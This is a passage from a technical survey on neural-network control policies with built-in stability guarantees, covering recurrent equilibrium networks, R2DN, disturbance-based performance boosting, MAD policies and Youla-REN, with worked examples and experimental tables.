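For m = 4, the neuron's equation gives w = 4 and the next memory is 3. For m = −4, it gives w = 0 and the next memory is −2. The distance between the two copies falls from 8 to 5, then to 3.25 one step later. In general, the difference in w between the copies is between 0 and 1 times the difference in m, so each step multiplies the distance by a factor between 0.5 and 0.75. An input shifts the neuron's equation equally for both copies, so these limits hold for any input sequence.

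This remains true even after a large training step. For example, changing the top-right entry of X from 1 to 10 gives A ≈ 0.21 and B₁ ≈ −0.15, and the distance still shrinks, to between 0.06 and 0.21 times its size. By contrast, raising B₁ directly from 0.25 to 0.6 would make positive memories grow by a factor of 1.1 at every time step.

### What the class contains

When G and J are zero, the neurons do not affect the memory, and the construction reduces to the earlier parameterisation of stable matrices. RENs therefore include all stable linear systems. They also include the earlier sets of contracting RNNs that Revay and colleagues compare (when D₁₁ = 0), all feedforward networks (when there is no memory), and stable linear systems placed before or after a static nonlinearity.

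As with the Sandwich layer, the matrix test rejects some weights that give a contracting update, because it allows for combinations of slopes that never occur. For example, it rejects m⁺ = 0.8(ReLU(m) − ReLU(−m)), although this equals 0.8m and so contracts. For practically important classes of activation, *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper conditions that admit more weight matrices.

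Wang and colleagues prove that for any contracting, Lipschitz system, any limit on the size of the inputs and any tolerance, some REN matches the system's output to within that tolerance at all times. The proof uses the fact that the effect of old inputs fades in such a system, so its output depends almost entirely on a finite window of recent inputs. A REN can store this window by shifting each input one place along its memory at every step, and then compute the output with a feedforward network.

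The theorem doesn't specify how many states and neurons are necessary, and the construction in its proof can be very wasteful. If the effect of an input shrinks by only 1% per step, it takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of its original size, so the window has to be hundreds of steps long. But if the system is linear with one state, a REN with one state represents it exactly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the approximating REN has the same Lipschitz bound as the system.

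### Fitting vibrations of a fighter jet

System identification means fitting a model to recorded inputs and outputs. It shows how much contraction and Lipschitz bounds reduce accuracy, though it doesn't test a policy. Revay and colleagues used recordings from an F-16 on the ground, in which a shaker on the wing vibrates the aircraft and three sensors measure the accelerations. They trained on four recordings of 73,728 samples and tested on three others. They compared RENs with 75 states and 150 neurons to an ordinary RNN and an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network that is easy to train. All the networks had about 118,000 parameters.

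The table gives the test error as a percentage of the size of the true output. It also gives the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found, which can't exceed γ.

| Bound γ | Error, acyclic | Largest ratio, acyclic | Error, full D₁₁ | Largest ratio, full D₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 8.8 | 30.3% | 9.1 |
| 20 | 25.7% | 17.5 | 26.8% | 17.1 |
| 40 | 20.1% | 36.7 | 21.8% | 36.0 |
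| 60 | 18.5% | 44.9 | 19.9% | 44.6 |
| 100 | 17.2% | 60.6 | 19.3% | 57.9 |
| none | 16.2% | 91.0 | 16.8% | 85.3 |

The REN without a Lipschitz bound was slightly more accurate than the LSTM, so contraction alone did not measurably reduce accuracy. A tight Lipschitz bound of γ = 10 nearly doubled the error. The network reached about 90% of this bound, so the error probably comes more from the limit on sensitivity than from a loose parameterisation. A separate plot shows that the two ordinary networks amplified small adversarial disturbances 290 and 980 times, while two Lipschitz-bounded RENs amplified them 37 and 8.6 times.

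The term D₁₁w also helped. An earlier contracting network without it had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN. Allowing cycles among the neurons did not help further, so the acyclic version is the better default.

### Learning an observer

Contraction gives a simple way to build an observer, which updates its estimate of a system's state from measurements. Suppose a contracting network also has the correctness property, meaning that when its estimate equals the true state, its next estimate equals the next true state. The true trajectory is then one of the network's trajectories. Since all of the network's trajectories converge to each other, its estimate converges to the true state from any starting value.

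A REN is contracting for every θ, so training only has to make it correct, which it does by minimising the one-step prediction error. A traditional observer is always correct in this sense because it adds a correction to an exact model, but the designer may struggle to make it converge from every starting estimate.

Training never makes the one-step error zero. If the error is at most ρ and contraction multiplies distances by at most a < 1 at each step, the errors add up to at most ρ/(1 − a) in the long run. With ρ = 0.01 and a = 0.9, the estimate ends up within 0.1 of the true state. Revay and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, in which ρ must bound the error for all states and inputs that can occur, not only those in the training data.

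One experiment tested the method on a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes processes such as combustion. The simulation tracked 51 points along a line, and the observer received only the value at the centre and the known value at the two ends. The REN had 51 states and 200 neurons and trained on 100,000 time steps. In the test, the true state started at 1 everywhere and the estimate at 0. The estimation error quickly fell to almost zero. A simulation that also started at 0 but had no measurement to correct it never reached the true state, so the correction was necessary. The evidence is a single plotted run without measurement noise.

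### Solving the layer and imposing structure

Running a REN with a full D₁₁ requires solving the neurons' equation at every time step, and training it requires differentiating through the solution. Revay and colleagues solved the equation with an iterative algorithm and used implicit differentiation for training, as in the projection layers. An acyclic REN avoids the iterations but still evaluates its neurons one at a time. This works well on ordinary processors but underuses a GPU, which is fast only when it can do many calculations in parallel.

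Sparsity patterns are hard to impose on a REN's weights because H = XᵀX + εI generally has no zero entries. The designer can make D₁₁ full or strictly lower triangular, but can't easily impose finer patterns, such as the repeated local connections of a convolutional network. RENs include convolutional networks in principle, but there is no obvious way to keep their structure during training. The number of parameters in the neural layer also grows with the square of the number of neurons.

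Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, address both limits with the robust recurrent deep network. They set D₁₁ = 0 and replace the activation σ with any feedforward network φ that has Lipschitz bound 1 for all its parameters, for instance a stack of Sandwich layers. The linear part then has to keep the loop through φ contracting. To ensure this, they let

H = XᵀX + εI + diag(C₁ᵀC₁, GGᵀ),

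where X now has only 2n rows and columns and C₁ and G are free. As before, E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ), A = E⁻¹H₂₁ and B₁ = E⁻¹G.

The one-state case shows why this works. Let a and b be the diagonal entries of XᵀX + εI, and f its off-diagonal entry, so |f| < √(ab). Since φ can't amplify differences, the distance between two memories is multiplied at each step by at most (|f| + |GC₁|)/E, where E = ½(a + b) + ½(C₁² + G²). The first term of E is at least √(ab), which exceeds |f|, and the second is at least |GC₁|, so this factor is below 1.

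This looks like a conservative small-gain argument because it uses only the bound on φ. Barbara and colleagues argue that it is less conservative than it looks, since training adjusts the linear part and φ together and can rescale the signals between them. The design also uses parameters more efficiently than a REN. When φ has L layers, it has about √L times as many neurons as a REN with the same number of parameters.

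They compared the two networks, with similar numbers of parameters, on the F-16 data, the reaction-diffusion observer, a control task and two image-classification tasks in which the network receives one pixel at a time. The times are for one time step in the first three tasks and for a whole image in the last two.

| Task | Acyclic REN | R2DN | Speed-up | Performance of R2DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
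| F-16 vibrations | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× | slightly worse |
| Observer | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× | better |
| Control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× | similar |
| MNIST digits, shuffled pixels | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× | similar |
| CIFAR-10 images | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× | slightly worse |

Training was also much faster in every task except the observer, where the network makes only one-step predictions and so runs fewer times per update. All these measurements were made on a GPU, which favours R2DN, so a small policy running on a robot's CPU might gain much less. The tests also cover only contracting networks without a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz version of R2DN requires D₂₂ = 0, which Barbara and colleagues say may limit its expressiveness when γ is small. In both networks, the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of memory states unless the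 designer restricts the linear part further.

*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) presents a version of the REN with an exact inverse. The inverse recovers the input sequence from the output sequence and is a network of the same type.

### Stable networks in unstable loops

None of these guarantees extends automatically to the closed loop. For example, the system x⁺ = 0.9x + u is stable, and the policy with memory m⁺ = 0.5m + x and action u = 0.1m is a contracting linear REN. But when the two run together, the state eventually grows by about 7% per step because each reinforces the other.

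A Lipschitz bound on the policy can keep the loop stable when the system itself is stable. Here the system has a gain of 10 and the policy has a gain of 0.2, so their product is 2. A REN with γ = 0.09 would reduce the product to at most 0.9, which is below 1, so the loop would be stable for every θ by the small-gain theorem.

The theorem doesn't apply to an unstable system such as x⁺ = 1.2x + u. A REN whose output is always zero is contracting and satisfies every Lipschitz bound, but it leaves this system unstable. Such a system needs a stabilising base controller alongside the REN, as in *React to Surprises*.

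## Learning over stabilising controllers when the state is measured

A learned policy added to a stabilising base controller can still destabilise the system. With the earlier base controller −0.7x, the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + v, where v is the learned policy's action. Setting v = 0.6x makes the state grow by 10% at every step. Keeping the learned policy's gain below 0.5 prevents this but excludes many good policies. *Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) avoids this limit by making the learned policy respond to disturbances instead of states.

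### Reconstructing the disturbance

A disturbance w is whatever moves the state apart from the modelled dynamics, such as a gust of wind. Let f be the model of the system with its base controller, so that x_t = f(x_{t−1}, v_{t−1}) + w_t. A policy that measures the whole state can recover the latest disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction:

ŵ_t = x_t − f(x_{t−1}, v_{t−1}).

It then computes v_t = M(ŵ_0, …, ŵ_t), where the operator M turns one sequence into another using only past and present values. The starting state counts as the first disturbance, so w_0 = x_0.

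Suppose x = 2 and v = −0.3 in the example. The model predicts 0.7, and if the sensor reads 0.9, the disturbance was 0.2. If the policy had chosen v = 5, the prediction would have been 6 and the reading 6.2, which gives the same disturbance. The action changes the state and the prediction equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. M's outputs therefore never affect its input, and M can't form an unstable feedback loop with the system.

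With v = 0.6ŵ, a single disturbance of 1 takes the state from 1 to 1.1, after which it halves at every step. The loop is stable even with v = 100ŵ, although the same disturbance sends the state to 100.5 before it decays.

Chemical engineers have used this structure, called internal model control, since the 1980s. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) applies it to "performance boosting", which means improving how an already stable system behaves before it settles.

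### All and only the stabilising policies

The theorem defines stability in terms of whole sequences. For a chosen p, a sequence w has finite norm if the sum of |w_t|^p over all t is finite or, for p = ∞, if the sequence is bounded. An operator is stable if it maps every finite-norm sequence to a finite-norm sequence. The closed loop is stable if the map from disturbances to states and actions has this property.

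With p = 2, stability implies that the state goes to zero, but only for disturbances that die out. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) notes that this setting excludes Gaussian noise that continues forever. With p = ∞, the disturbance may continue if it is bounded, but the theorem then guarantees only a bounded state.

The full policy is u = K′(x) + M(ŵ), where K′ is the base controller. In *Neural System Level Synthesis*, Furieri and colleagues prove two statements about it for an exact model:

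1. Suppose K′ keeps the states and actions at finite norm for all finite-norm disturbances and added actions. Then every stable M gives a stable closed loop.
2. Suppose K′ is also a stable operator itself. Then every stable closed loop that any causal policy can produce comes from some stable M.

The first statement follows because a stable M turns finite-norm disturbances into finite-norm added actions. To prove the second, take any stabilising policy C. Under C, the disturbances w produce states Ψˣ(w) and actions Ψᵘ(w). Let M = Ψᵘ − K′(Ψˣ), which is stable because it combines stable operators. C and the base controller with M added start from the same state, and M supplies the difference between C's action and the base controller's. The two policies therefore take the same first action, reach the same next state, and agree at every later step.

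With v = −0.2x, the example becomes x⁺ = 0.3x. The M that reproduces this v has a memory m_t = 0.3m_{t−1} + ŵ_t and outputs −0.2m_t. The destabilising choice v = 0.6x would need the memory m_t = 1.1m_{t−1} + ŵ_t, which grows without bound, so no stable M reproduces it.

The extra condition in the second statement excludes some common controllers. For example, the stable system x⁺ = 0.5x + u could have the base controller u = −0.1s, where s is the sum of all states so far. Engineers use this integral action to remove constant errors. The loop is stable, but the controller is not a stable operator, because a single non-zero state changes its output permanently. The policy u = 0 also keeps this system stable, but a stable M can't reproduce it. After a disturbance of 1, the states under u = 0 add up to 2, so M's output would have to settle at 0.2 to cancel the base controller. Every stable M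 is still safe with this base controller, but the class is no longer complete.

Searching over M is also easier than searching over policies directly, because averages and compositions of stable operators are always stable, while the average of two stabilising policies can be destabilising. An earlier nonlinear version of system level synthesis searched for the maps Ψˣ and Ψᵘ and had to enforce an equation linking them to the dynamics. With a base controller, the simulation satisfies that equation automatically.

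### From all stable operators to a finite network

The set of all stable operators is infinite-dimensional, so no finite-dimensional θ can describe all of it. Both papers use a REN for M, parameterised so that it is stable with p = 2 for every θ. The first statement of the theorem then applies to every θ, but the second may not hold for this smaller class of operators.

RENs can approximate any contracting, Lipschitz system, but some stable operators are not Lipschitz. For example, squaring each disturbance maps every sequence with a finite sum of squares to another such sequence, but its slope is unbounded. In the 2024 paper, Furieri and colleagues say it is unknown whether the RENs they use can approximate every stable operator arbitrarily well. In *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025) expect the gap to be small in practice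 for a sufficiently rich network. This is plausible for smooth tasks with bounded disturbances, but they do not prove it.

A constant bias in the REN could make M output a constant action forever, so the 2024 paper lets the biases vary over the training horizon and sets them to zero afterwards. The policy can then follow a learned schedule at first without losing stability in the long run.

Training simulates the closed loop for T steps on sampled disturbances and differentiates the cost through the simulation, treating the steps as layers of one deep network. The stability guarantee holds for all time, even though the cost covers only those T steps.

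### Vehicles in a narrow passage

The experiments in *Neural System Level Synthesis* used simulated vehicles with drag. The base controller pushed each vehicle towards its target with a force proportional to the distance between them. In one task, two vehicles had to pass through a narrow valley, and training used 500 random starting positions. In the other, twelve vehicles had to swap places. Training used trajectories of 5 seconds, or 100 time steps, and the loss penalised distance from the targets, control effort and closeness to other vehicles or obstacles.

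The trained vehicles avoided collisions in the plotted runs. For ten random starts in the valley, Furieri and colleagues continued the simulation to 500 steps. The accumulated cost levelled off both before and after training, which means the vehicles settled at their targets. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in the valley, where the drag was nonlinear. Its guarantee there was for p = ∞, which would allow the vehicles to keep moving near their targets. The paper doesn't compare the method with other policies.

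The 2024 paper makes that comparison on a similar valley task, with 100 training starts and a REN with 8 states and 8 neurons. One alternative was an online optimiser that corrected the base controller only as much as needed to satisfy a barrier-function condition for two steps. The other was a REN of almost the same size that lacked the stability parameterisation and chose the added action directly from the state. The cost below is the sum of squared distances from the targets, averaged over 20 test starts.

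| Policy | Parameters | Cost | Behaviour in the plotted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance boosting | 864 | 20.94 | reached the targets |
| Barrier function, solved online | – | 25.81 | got stuck from a symmetric start |
| REN without a stability guarantee | 861 | 26.60 | reached the targets, then drifted away |

The unconstrained REN drifted away after the training horizon. Furieri and colleagues also stopped their own training after 25%, 50% and 75% of the epochs. The paths were worse than after full training, but the vehicles still settled at their targets.

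Because stability doesn't depend on the cost, the designer can use costs that would be hard to handle with classical optimal control. In another task, two vehicles had to visit three waypoints in different orders. The 2024 paper expressed rules such as "don't visit b before c" in temporal logic and translated them into minima and maxima over the whole trajectory. After training a REN with 32 states and 32 neurons, the vehicles visited the waypoints in the right order in the plotted runs.

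### Collision avoidance is only part of the cost

The theorem guarantees that the vehicles settle, but not that they avoid each other on the way. In the valley tasks, only penalties in the training loss discourage collisions, and these rise steeply as vehicles approach each other or an obstacle. Because the penalties are finite, training can produce a policy that collides if avoiding the collision would increase the rest of the loss by more. The penalties are also evaluated only on the sampled disturbances and over the training horizon.

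A separate test in the 2024 paper measured how much such penalties help. Each vehicle was allowed to overshoot its target vertically by at most 0.1. Without a term for this limit, the vehicles violated it 67.49% of the time on average over 100 runs. Adding a penalty for violating the barrier condition h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − c)h(x), with c between 0 and 1, reduced this to 5.43%. The function h adds the two vehicles' margins together, so one vehicle can overshoot while h stays positive. A separate barrier for each vehicle might therefore do better, but a penalty still would not guarantee the limit. Furieri and colleagues describe enforcing such limits by design as an open challenge.

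Giacomelli and colleagues handle limits more systematically during training. Their algorithm alternates between projecting a copy of each simulated trajectory onto the permitted states and actions and training the policy to bring its own trajectories closer to the copies. This produced smaller violations than barrier penalties, but more cautious behaviour. The policy remains stable even if the algorithm stops early, because θ still describes a stable operator. Whether the policy respects the limits depends on the algorithm converging, which they haven't proved, and convergence would cover only the sampled trajectories.

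Actuator limits can also undermine stability. If |u| ≤ 1 in x⁺ = 1.2x + u, no controller can recover from a state above 5, so the base controller no longer satisfies the theorem's assumption for all added actions. An M that reacts strongly to a small disturbance could push the state past 5. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) therefore limits the size of the learned action so that it can't destabilise the inner loop.

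### When the model is wrong

If the model is inexact, the added action no longer cancels completely. Suppose the real growth factor in the example is 1.3 instead of 1.2. With the base controller, the real loop is x⁺ = 0.6x + v, but the policy still predicts 0.5x + v. The reconstructed disturbance becomes

ŵ_t = w_t + 0.1x_{t−1},

which depends on the state and therefore on earlier actions. If v = 5ŵ, the resulting loop is unstable and the state eventually grows by about 7% per step.

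The 2024 paper restores the guarantee by limiting M's gain. Let δ be the gain of the model error, G the gain of the real system from disturbances and added actions to states, and g the gain of M. Then ‖ŵ‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + δ(‖x‖ + ‖v‖), ‖x‖ ≤ G(‖v‖ + ‖w‖) and ‖v‖ ≤ g‖ŵ‖. Combining these inequalities gives

(1 − gδ(G + 1))·‖ŵ‖ ≤ (1 + δG)·‖w‖,

so the loop is stable if g < 1/(δ(G + 1)).

In the example, δ = 0.1 and G = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the limit on g is about 2.9. If the model error shrinks to 0.01, the limit rises to about 33, and with an exact model there is no limit. For a policy that responds directly to the state, the small-gain theorem would limit the gain to 1/G = 0.4, however accurate the model is.

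The condition is somewhat conservative. For v = kŵ, the example is stable for any k between −10 and 4. The condition would give exactly 4 without the "+1", which allows for errors in how the model predicts the effect of the action, though this example has none.

A REN with a prescribed Lipschitz bound and no biases can satisfy the limit for every θ. Finding δ is harder, and Furieri and colleagues call it cumbersome for general nonlinear systems. They didn't compute it in their test, where the vehicles were 10% lighter or heavier than the model assumed. The plotted trajectories remained stable, which supports the method but doesn't certify the policy. G must also be finite, so the base controller has to stabilise the real system, not just the model.

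The guarantee also assumes that θ stays fixed while the policy runs. If θ changes, the memory m⁺ = Am can grow even when every A is stable. Suppose A alternates between the two stable matrices from the first section, with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0) and rows (0, 0), (2, 0.5). Starting from (1, 0), the second matrix gives (0, 2) and the first then gives (4, 0), so the memory quadruples every two steps. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) gives gain conditions under which a designer can update such a controller during operation without losing stability.

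### Magnitude and direction policies

Standard reinforcement learning policies respond directly to the state. A disturbance-based policy can in principle produce the same behaviour, but M must then reproduce how past disturbances led to the current state. In the linear example this takes one memory value, but in a nonlinear system M has to imitate the nonlinear closed loop. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, argue that this makes even simple state feedback hard to learn. Their magnitude and direction (MAD) policy brings the state back in a restricted role:

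v_t = |M_t(ŵ) + a_t(x_0)| · D_t(x), with |D_t(x)| ≤ 1.

The first factor sets the action's maximum size. It has finite norm and depends on the reconstructed disturbances and a term a_t, which depends only on the starting state and time. The factor D, which can be an ordinary neural network with bounded output, sets the direction and can reduce the size. Since |v_t| never exceeds the first factor, the added actions have finite norm whatever D outputs. For example, if the first factor is 0.9ᵗ in x⁺ = 0.5x + v, the state goes to zero even when D always pushes it away from zero.

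With an exact model and all stable operators available, the MAD policies are again exactly the stabilising policies. With a smaller set of operators, such as those a network can represent, they include every policy that uses M alone and may include others. In the proof, D can depend on the whole history, but in the experiments its network receives only the current state, so the inclusion may not hold for the trained version. With an inexact model, M must satisfy the same gain limit as before.

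MAD's main advantage for reinforcement learning is that it can work without a model. Dropping M leaves v_t = |a_t(x_0)|·D_t(x), which is stable for every θ as long as the system itself is stable. Without a model, a policy that relies only on reconstructed disturbances can't respond to the state. But the model-free version can apply only a fixed total amount of action, which runs out over time. If a_t shrinks by 10% per step, only about 0.5% remains after 50 steps, so the learned part can barely respond to a gust that arrives then.

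Furieri and colleagues trained these policies with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method, to steer two vehicles through a corridor. For M and a they used linear recurrent units, which are stable because each memory value shrinks by a factor below 1 at every step. The MAD policy and the disturbance-based policy had about 1,900 parameters each, and an ordinary network had about 450. To test generalisation, the researchers swapped the vehicles' starting areas, so their paths no longer had to cross.

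On this test, MAD clearly outperformed the disturbance-based policy, both with and without the model, and closely matched the ordinary network. The version with the model learned faster. These results suggest that responding to the state helps a policy generalise, and that the stability guarantee did not reduce performance much here. The evidence comes from learning curves on a single task, in which the base controller could already reach the targets.

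Later work extends this separation between a stable magnitude and a bounded direction. *Context-Enriched Performance Boosting via Operator Decomposition* (2026) lets the bounded part depend on signals besides the state. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) gives each unit in a simulated voltage-control network its own MAD policy, with a REN of six states and six neurons to set the magnitude. The units also exchange the RENs' outputs, which creates new feedback loops between them, so a stable REN in each unit isn't enough to make the whole network stable. The 2024 paper avoids these loops by letting each unit's operator use only that unit's own reconstructed disturbance.

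## Learning over stabilising controllers from partial measurements

A policy that measures the whole state can recover each disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state. With fewer sensors this doesn't work, because an error in a position reading can look the same as a disturbance. *React to Surprises* (Barbara and colleagues) therefore uses an observer to estimate the state and trains a network that responds only to the part of each measurement the observer did not predict. This policy class, the Youla-REN, keeps the loop stable for every value of its parameters θ, but the kind of stability depends on the system and on what the sensors measure.

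### Observers and innovations

An observer runs a copy of the model next to the real system and corrects it with each measurement. Suppose a disturbance w acts on the earlier system, so that x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, and the sensor reads y = x + v, where v is noise. One possible observer is

x̂⁺ = 1.2x̂ + u + 0.9ỹ, where ỹ = y − x̂.

Here x̂ is the estimate and ỹ is the innovation, the measurement minus its prediction. If x̂ = 2 and the sensor reads 2.3, the innovation is 0.3.

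The policy applies the base controller to the estimate and adds the output of a learned system Q, the Youla parameter, which may have memory but receives only the innovations:

u = −0.7x̂ + Q(ỹ).

Let e = x − x̂ be the observer's error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the system's gives

e⁺ = 0.3e + w − 0.9v.

The action cancels, as it did when the policy measured the whole state, so the innovation ỹ = e + v depends only on the disturbance, the noise and the initial error. The state follows x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.7e + Q(ỹ) + w, and every stable Q keeps this loop stable.

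The same construction works for any linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with measurements y = Cx + v. The designer chooses matrices K and L that make A − BK and A − LC stable, and uses u = −Kx̂ + Q(ỹ). Such matrices exist if the actuators can influence every unstable part of the system and the sensors can detect it. Wang and colleagues write the response of the loop as

z = T₀d + T₁Q(T₂d),

where d contains the disturbances and noise, z contains the states and actions, and T₀, T₁ and T₂ are fixed stable linear systems. Averaging two choices of Q averages their responses, so any cost that is convex in the states and actions is also convex in Q. Training a network is still a non-convex problem, because Q depends nonlinearly on θ.

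### Every stabilising controller of a linear system

In the 1970s, Youla and Kučera independently showed that varying a stable linear system Q produces all the linear controllers that stabilise a given linear system, and only those. According to *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), later researchers extended this result to nonlinear systems, but with more abstract descriptions of the system and controller that are hard to use in training. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) made the idea trainable by using a REN for Q. Wang and colleagues then proved that, for a linear system with partial measurements, a controller makes the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz if and only if it can be produced by a contracting and Lipschitz Q.

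The policy class includes every controller C whose closed loop is contracting and Lipschitz. The proof builds a Q that contains copies of C and the observer. This Q adds the innovation to the predicted measurement to recover y, computes C's action, and outputs that action minus the base controller's, so the total action is exactly C's. Q is stable because it has the same internal equations as the loop between C and the system, with the innovation in place of the disturbance and noise.

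For example, without disturbances, the controller u = −y changes the scalar system to x⁺ = 0.2x. The Q that reproduces this controller has the memory m⁺ = 0.2m − 0.1ỹ and outputs −0.3m − ỹ. The controller u = −0.1y is too weak to stabilise the system and gives x⁺ = 1.1x. To reproduce it, Q would need the unstable memory m⁺ = 1.1m + 0.8ỹ.

### Residual reinforcement learning

Roboticists often use a simpler method, which adds a learned policy's action to that of an existing controller. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the controller is hand-engineered and the learned policy receives the state directly. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) tested the same idea on six simulated manipulation tasks, some with sensor noise or an incorrect model. It reports substantial improvements over the initial controllers, including on long tasks where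 reinforcement learning alone failed. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), later work applies residual learning to policies trained from demonstrations, in one case with a bound on the correction.

Residual learning is easy to use because it needs neither a model nor an observer. But it has no general stability guarantee, because the learned action changes the measurements that the learned policy receives next. The residual form can express destabilising controllers as well as every stabilising one. In the scalar example, adding 0.6y to the base controller destabilises the loop, while adding 0.6ỹ keeps it stable.

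The small-gain theorem can certify a residual policy whose gain is low enough. Another option is to limit the size of the learned action. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) derives such a limit from the stability of the base controller, and under its assumptions the tracking error stays within a known bound. Such a limit keeps the state bounded but doesn't guarantee that it converges to zero. If the scalar system's learned action is 0.6x, capped at 1 in size, the state moves away from zero and settles at 2 or −2.

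### Which guarantee holds where

For nonlinear systems, Barbara and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The base controller already gives the loop the type of stability that the theorem is about.
2. The observer is contracting and Lipschitz.
3. The observer is correct, so without disturbances an exact estimate stays exact.
4. The functions involved are sufficiently smooth.

As in the section on RENs, the second and third assumptions make the observer's error vanish when there are no disturbances. They don't require the system itself to be stable.

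The guarantees also depend on which kind of stability the designer wants. A loop is finite-gain stable if its gain from disturbances to states and actions is finite, a property that compares each run with a known equilibrium. Contraction and Lipschitz bounds compare any two runs with each other. Barbara and colleagues argue that learned policies need this stronger property because they have to work in conditions absent from training.

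| System and measurements | Required of Q | Guaranteed for the loop | Which controllers the class contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, partial | Contracting, Lipschitz | Contracting, Lipschitz | All with this guarantee |
| Nonlinear, exact state | Contracting, Lipschitz | Contracting, Lipschitz | All with this guarantee |
| Nonlinear, partial | Finite-gain stable | Finite-gain stable | All with this guarantee, if the base controller is itself finite-gain stable |
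| Nonlinear, partial | Contracting, Lipschitz | Trajectories stay in a tube | All with contracting, Lipschitz loops, for a standard form of observer |

The second row is a contraction version of the measured-state theorem from the previous section. The third row's result holds because the true trajectory is a run of the observer with an extra disturbance. The observer is contracting and Lipschitz, so the size of the disturbances bounds its error for every sequence of actions. The innovations are therefore bounded, and so are Q's output and the base loop's response.

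### A loop that loses contraction

One might expect a contracting and Lipschitz Q to make the loop contracting in the last row as well. Barbara and colleagues disprove this with the system

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + (u − η) + w, with y = x,

where η is a known reference signal and w an unknown disturbance. The system is contracting without any control, so the base controller can be zero. The observer is a copy of the model, x̂⁺ = 0.5|x̂| + (u − η), and

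Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0).

Q has no memory and a slope of at most 5 in size, so it is contracting and Lipschitz. All four assumptions hold.

Subtracting the observer from the system gives the next innovation:

ỹ⁺ = 0.5|x̂ + ỹ| − 0.5|x̂| + w.

The action cancels, but the next innovation still depends on the estimate x̂, which earlier actions determine. Suppose ỹ = 1 and w = 2. The next innovation is 2.5 if x̂ = 3 and 1.5 if x̂ = −3. Q can therefore change its own future input by moving the estimate across zero. If the system had 0.5x instead of 0.5|x|, the equation would be ỹ⁺ = 0.5ỹ + w, and this feedback would disappear.

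The table shows two runs with η = 0 and w = 2 at every step. Run A starts with x = 0 and x̂ = −1, and run B with x = −1 and x̂ = 0.

| Step | x, run A | ỹ, run A | u, run A | x, run B | ỹ, run B | u, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −10 |
| 2 | −2.75 | 1.25 | −3.75 | −6.75 | 3.25 | −13.75 |
| 3 | −0.38 | 1.38 | −4.38 | −8.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
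| 4 | −2.19 | 1.31 | −4.06 | 6.19 | 1.81 | −6.56 |

Both runs receive the same disturbance, but run A settles at x ≈ −1.44 while run B approaches a cycle through about 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. Because the two runs do not converge to each other, the loop is not contracting.

The sensor in this example measures the whole state, but the observer doesn't use the measurements. If the designer predicted each state from the previous measured state instead, the innovation would equal the disturbance and the loop would be contracting, as listed in the second row of the guarantees table. The designer can't do this when the sensor measures only part of the state.

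### Trajectories that stay in a tube

Run B is erratic but bounded. The difference between |x| and |x̂| is at most |ỹ|, so |ỹ⁺| ≤ 0.5|ỹ| + |w|. With w = 2, the innovation therefore ends up between −4 and 4 for any policy. Q's action is then between −17.5 and 0, which keeps the state between −31 and 31 in the long run.

Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this bound, which they call d-tube contraction. If two runs have the same known and unknown inputs, the distance between them at time t is at most

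καᵗ + c·D.

Here α is below 1, κ depends on the starting states, and D is the largest disturbance so far. The first term decays to zero, so the distance between the runs ends up at most proportional to D. A similar inequality, with sums over time, replaces the Lipschitz bound.

The constant c depends on Q. Every θ gives some tube, but training can make the tube much wider unless the designer also fixes a Lipschitz bound for Q.

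The loop still responds smoothly to known inputs such as η, because the observer receives them too. Without disturbances, the loop is contracting if the observer starts from the true state, and if the starting state is unknown, the trajectories still converge after a transient. *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) had proved this disturbance-free case and had already given an example of a loop, with 0.5 sin x in place of 0.5|x|, that loses contraction under a constant disturbance.

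A small enough gain restores full contraction. In the example with 0.5|x|, let M be the larger of the differences in x and x̂ between two runs. The model at least halves these differences, and the innovations differ by at most 2M, so a Q with slope at most g adds at most 2gM. The next differences are therefore at most (0.5 + 2g)M, which is less than M if g < 0.25. The Q in the counterexample has a slope 20 times this limit.

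### Which nonlinear controllers the class contains

The argument that places a controller C inside Q also works for nonlinear systems, but with a complication. Q then contains the loop between C and the observer, so C has to stabilise the observer as well as the real system. Barbara and colleagues show that this follows automatically if the observer is the model plus a correction that depends on the innovation and on known inputs:

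x̂⁺ = f(x̂, η, u) + L(η, y − h(x̂)),

where h predicts the measurement from the state. L must be Lipschitz, and the base controller must act on the estimate. The innovation then enters the observer just as a disturbance enters the real system, and C can handle all such disturbances by assumption.

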